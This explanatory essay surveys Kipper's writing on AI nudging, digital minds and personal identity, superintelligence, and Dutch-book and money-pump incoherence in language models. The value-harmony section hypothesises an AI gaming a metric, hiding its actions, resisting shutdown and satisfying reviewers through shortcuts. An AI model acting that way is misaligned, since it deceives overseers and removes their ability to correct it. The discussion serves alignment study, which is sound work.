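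Kipper's definition, however, leaves out the purpose of the nudges. A smoker who wants to quit might install an app that learns when cravings come and sends the right message each time. Its nudges could be individualized, frequent and highly effective, but they would help the smoker act on a decision already made. Sunstein similarly says that the ethical objections become much weaker if a nudge helps people find their way, at least if they can trust whoever designed it. Trusting the company behind the app is difficult because it could later use what it knows about the smoker's weak moments to sell something. The smoker is safer if the data stays on the phone and the app is easy to delete.

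Kipper ends the 2023 chapter by sketching how people could avoid both the development and the use of large-scale nudges. Intervening in development seems more promising, because a company needs data about each person and the chance to test different versions on them to individualize a nudge, and a law can limit both without defining manipulation. Rules about use would need an authority that can inspect what a system showed to different people and why. Even if nobody can explain how the system chose the nudges, the authority could at least compare what happens to users with and without them, the same kind of check that reveals a biased diagnostic program.

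## Machine minds and superintelligence

The sixth chapter of Kipper's book is titled "The digitization of the mind and the future of humanity". In 2016 he also published an essay, "Muss ich ein Mensch sein?" ("Must I be a human?"). Both titles raise the question of whether something other than a human being could have a mind like ours, but neither they nor the summaries of his papers show whether he thinks that machines could be conscious or that their interests could count morally. He has published a view on a related question, which is what makes someone the same person over time.

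It helps to separate four questions about a digital mind: whether it is intelligent, whether it is conscious (has experiences), whether it has moral status (its interests count for its own sake), and, if it is a copy of a particular person, whether it is that person.

### Intelligence, consciousness and moral status

Suppose engineers scan Anna's brain and write a program that does everything her brain did. It answers her emails as she would and plays chess as well as she did. By Kipper's definition, the program is probably an AI because someone created it, although its abilities come from natural selection and Anna's education. It is also as intelligent as she was, if intelligence depends on how a system solves problems.

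Whether it is conscious is much harder to say. The usual argument that it could be starts with a slower procedure, in which surgeons replace Anna's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. Her speech depends on those signals, so she keeps saying that she feels fine. If her consciousness disappeared along the way, it either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded while she insisted that nothing had changed, and both seem strange. Sceptics reply that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and that consciousness may depend on the brain's biology as well as its pattern of signals.

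The argument shows that losing consciousness in this way would be odd, but not that it is impossible. It also shows why testing for consciousness is so difficult, since Anna would give the same reports whether or not she had stopped feeling anything. Reports from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are even weaker evidence, because these models learned to write from people's descriptions of their own feelings.

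A being might have experiences without being able to suffer or want anything, so its moral status is a further question. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken*, hold that nobody can rule out future AIs that have preferences and can suffer. They recommend that ethics committees supervise research on self-improving, brain-like systems that are very likely to be able to suffer, much as they supervise experiments on animals.

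"Very likely" is a high standard when nobody knows how to estimate the probability that a program suffers. A company could run a million copies of one program. If there is a 1% chance that they suffer, the expected number of suffering beings is 10,000, which seems enough to justify some supervision.

### Would the copy be Anna?

Suppose now that the scan destroys Anna's brain. The program remembers her childhood and worries about her children. One can imagine that Anna has woken up inside a computer, or just as easily that she is dead and something else has her memories.

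Kipper (2016) argues in *Substance and the Concept of Personal Identity* that in nearly all imagined cases, people can conceive both that the person survives and that the person does not. He considers several explanations, some based on what personal identity is and others on how people know about it, and finds none satisfactory.

Kipper's own explanation concerns the concept of personal identity. A mental substance is a thing such as a soul, which has a person's thoughts and could stay the same while the body and the memories change. In his view, if mental substances or something like them exist, they are what makes someone the same person, but there can still be persons without them. The word "water" works in a similar way. Water is H₂O because that is what chemists found in lakes and rivers, and if they had found something else there, water would have been that instead.

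This explains why both outcomes are conceivable. The story about Anna mentions a brain, a program and some memories, but not whether she has a soul or where it went. Readers can fill this gap either way, even if they don't believe in souls, because it is enough that their concept of a person allows for souls.

Kipper concludes that his finding casts doubt on how philosophers usually set up thought experiments about personal identity. They describe a case, ask whether the person survives, and treat the answer as evidence of what survival consists in. But the answer may depend on whether the reader was picturing something like a soul. A more careful thought experiment would state that there are no souls before asking whether the person survives.

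Applying this to a copied mind is an inference that Kipper may not draw. If there are souls, Anna's survival depends on whether hers moved to the computer, which no scan could show. If there are none, the thought that she might be gone although her memories continue is weak evidence that she is gone, since people would find this conceivable whether or not she was. The thought that she has woken up is equally weak evidence that she survived, so something else has to settle whether she did.

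One candidate is psychological continuity, a view that goes back to John Locke. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that this view requires the later person to have developed psychologically out of the earlier one, through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits. On this view Anna survives, at least if the program counts as a person. But suppose the company runs the program on two computers, producing P and Q. If Anna is both P and Q, then P is Q. Yet P and Q are clearly two, because the company could delete one and keep the other. A defender can add that continuity preserves identity only if there is no second copy. Then Anna's survival on one computer would depend on whether the program is also running on another.

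In *You Survive Teletransportation*, Hidalgo discusses a machine that destroys a person's brain and body and builds identical ones elsewhere. Many people think it would kill them. Hidalgo argues that anyone who survives ordinary life would also survive the machine, because there is no relevant difference between the two cases. He admits that his argument may also show that people have little self-interested reason to care about surviving at all.

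This is hard to accept when the scan leaves the brain intact. Anna gets up from the scanner, and an engineer tells her the copy is running and she can now die without losing anything. Few people would agree to that. They may be wrong, but their reluctance is a reason to be careful about any scan that destroys the brain.

If the copy can suffer, its suffering matters morally whether or not it is Anna. If it has no experiences, most people would say that nobody has survived, however many of Anna's memories it stores.

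### Value harmony

Chapter 5 of Kipper's book is titled "Superintelligence and value harmony". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Value harmony" (*Wertharmonie*) appears to mean agreement between an AI's goals and human values, which English-language researchers usually call value alignment. The publisher's description doesn't mention superintelligence, so it gives no indication of Kipper's approach to the subject beyond the chapter title.

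An example illustrates the standard worry. Suppose a health ministry gives an AI the goal of keeping the number of reported infections as low as possible. The AI could achieve this by preventing infections or by preventing tests. If a weak system tried to stop the testing, officials would notice and switch it off. A much more capable system would foresee this. Being switched off would let the number rise again, so the system would have a reason to hide what it is doing or to make itself hard to switch off. It doesn't need to hate anyone or be conscious. It may also understand perfectly well that the ministry wanted healthy people, without having that as its own goal.

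Much the same holds for other goals, because money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost all of them. Mannino and colleagues argue that humans dominate the planet because they are the most intelligent species, and that by the end of the century AI could be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees. They add that an AI could in principle have any goal, and that only a tiny subset of possible goals are humane.

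That last point is weaker than it seems, because AI developers don't pick goals at random. Most possible arrangements of steel aren't bridges, but engineers build bridges all the time. Unlike an engineer, who can inspect the bridge, AI developers mostly see behaviour. They reward a system for good results, and more than one goal can lead to the same results in training. As long as reviewers catch every shortcut, a system that aims to do the job properly behaves just like one that aims to satisfy the reviewers. The two behave differently when reviewers start missing shortcuts, which will happen more often as systems become better at the job than the reviewers are.

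A system that rarely cheats is still likely to do so at least once over many tasks. If it cheats on 1% of its tasks, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. However, cheating on a task is far less extreme than trying to escape human control.

### Betting against a language model

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, Kipper published an essay titled "Wir müssen über Sprachmodelle reden" ("We Need to Talk About Language Models"). In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Kipper consider two principles that philosophers often regard as requirements of rationality: an agent's probabilities should fit together, and its preferences should not run in a circle. Language models often violate both. The three researchers consider this a serious safety concern because people increasingly use such models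 to act for them, for example in automated negotiations.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts all of them. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a study of whether language models reason consistently about probabilities, contains several real examples. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate chat, it gave a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would win. If the model bets in line with these numbers, it will pay $50 for a ticket that returns $100 if a Democrat wins, and $55 for one that returns $100 if not. A trader can sell it both for $105:

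| Winner | First ticket returns | Second ticket returns | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat | $100 | $0 | −$5 |
| Anyone else | $0 | $100 | −$5 |

If the sum of the two probabilities, s, is more than 1, the model is certain to lose s − 1 for every dollar the tickets pay out. If s is less than 1, the trader buys both tickets from the model instead. The same model gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, so it would have lost $23.

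Other mistakes are less obvious. The model gave an 80% chance that the chipmaker Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, but a 90% chance that it would close below $140. Any price below $140 is also below $150, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Suppose a ticket on each event pays $100 if the event happens. A trader could sell the model the $140 ticket for $90 and buy the $150 ticket from it for $80. The model loses only $10 if both tickets pay or neither does. If the lowest closing price is between $140 and $150, it also owes the trader $100.

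A money pump exploits preferences instead of probabilities. Suppose an AI agent that books travel prefers hotel A to hotel B because it is closer, B to C because it is cheaper, and C to A because it is quieter. If it has a booking at C, it will pay a dollar to switch to B, another to switch to A, and a third to switch back to C. It then has its original booking and three dollars less, and nothing in its preferences stops it from making the same trades again.

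An agent that foresaw the whole sequence of trades could refuse the first one. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers this objection by arguing that foresight blocks only the standard money pump, since other versions work even against agents who look ahead. For a booking agent, the simpler protection is a limit on how often it can change a reservation.

### How serious the problem is

Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that because language models calculate which words are likely to come next in a text, their predictions are bound to be incoherent and some of their preferences are bound to be intransitive (for example, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

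The experimental results are less discouraging. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models and found that their preferences were generally transitive, with violations only in versions that Meta had trained further for chatting and following instructions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that models also follow the rules of rational choice much better when they reason more before answering. The Gemini examples come from a low reasoning setting and a model that is now old. Goldstein could still be right in principle, since a model might have circular preferences in cases that it almost never encounters, though a trader who can try thousands of offers needs to find only one such case.

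Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper propose adding a "rationality layer" that corrects the model's answers. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so they treat its answers like the opinions of a group and combine them with methods from voting theory. For probabilities, the layer samples the model's answers and derives a coherent set from them. The simplest correction to the election numbers would be to divide both by 1.05. This gives 47.6% and 52.4%, so the two tickets together cost exactly the $100 they return.

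For preferences, the layer uses the results of pairwise votes to repeatedly divide the options into a higher and a lower group, each time choosing the division with the most support. Suppose that in 100 samples the model prefers A to B 70 times, B to C 60 times, and C to A 55 times. In a simple version of the method, putting A above the other two has the most support, with a lead of 40 votes over B and a deficit of 10 against C. B then goes above C. The final order, A, B, C, overrules only the narrowest majority, 55 to 45. The correction is easy to explain because a developer can see which majority was overruled and by what margin it had won.

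However, the layer can only correct conflicts that it detects. Gemini gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". To correct this, the layer would have to detect that the two questions are the same. The task grows quickly with the number of related questions, since even 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers.

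### Coherent and still bad

Coherent preferences need not be good ones. A medical AI might prefer curing a patient to doing nothing, and doing nothing to harming the patient. An AI with the reverse preferences would be just as coherent, and no money pump would work against either. Any ranking without cycles stays coherent when reversed, so we can never use a coherence test to distinguish a helpful system from its exact opposite. A rationality layer can keep clever traders from exploiting the system's owner and still leave the patient at risk of harm.

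Making a system immune to money pumps could even make it more dangerous if its goals are bad. The system would waste less, and people would lose one possible defence, using money pumps to drain its resources. Booking agents should still be protected from fraud, but this risk is a reason to check a system's goals before making it better at pursuing them.

Some arguments for existential risk from AI assume that capable systems will become coherent anyway, because incoherent ones lose out. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the mathematical results cited for this assumption do not establish it. For example, an agent with circular preferences could avoid exploitation by refusing any trade that leaves it with something worse than an option it has already given up. Competition might then produce agents that are hard to exploit but not fully coherent, unless developers make them coherent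 with something like the layer that Kipper and his colleagues propose.
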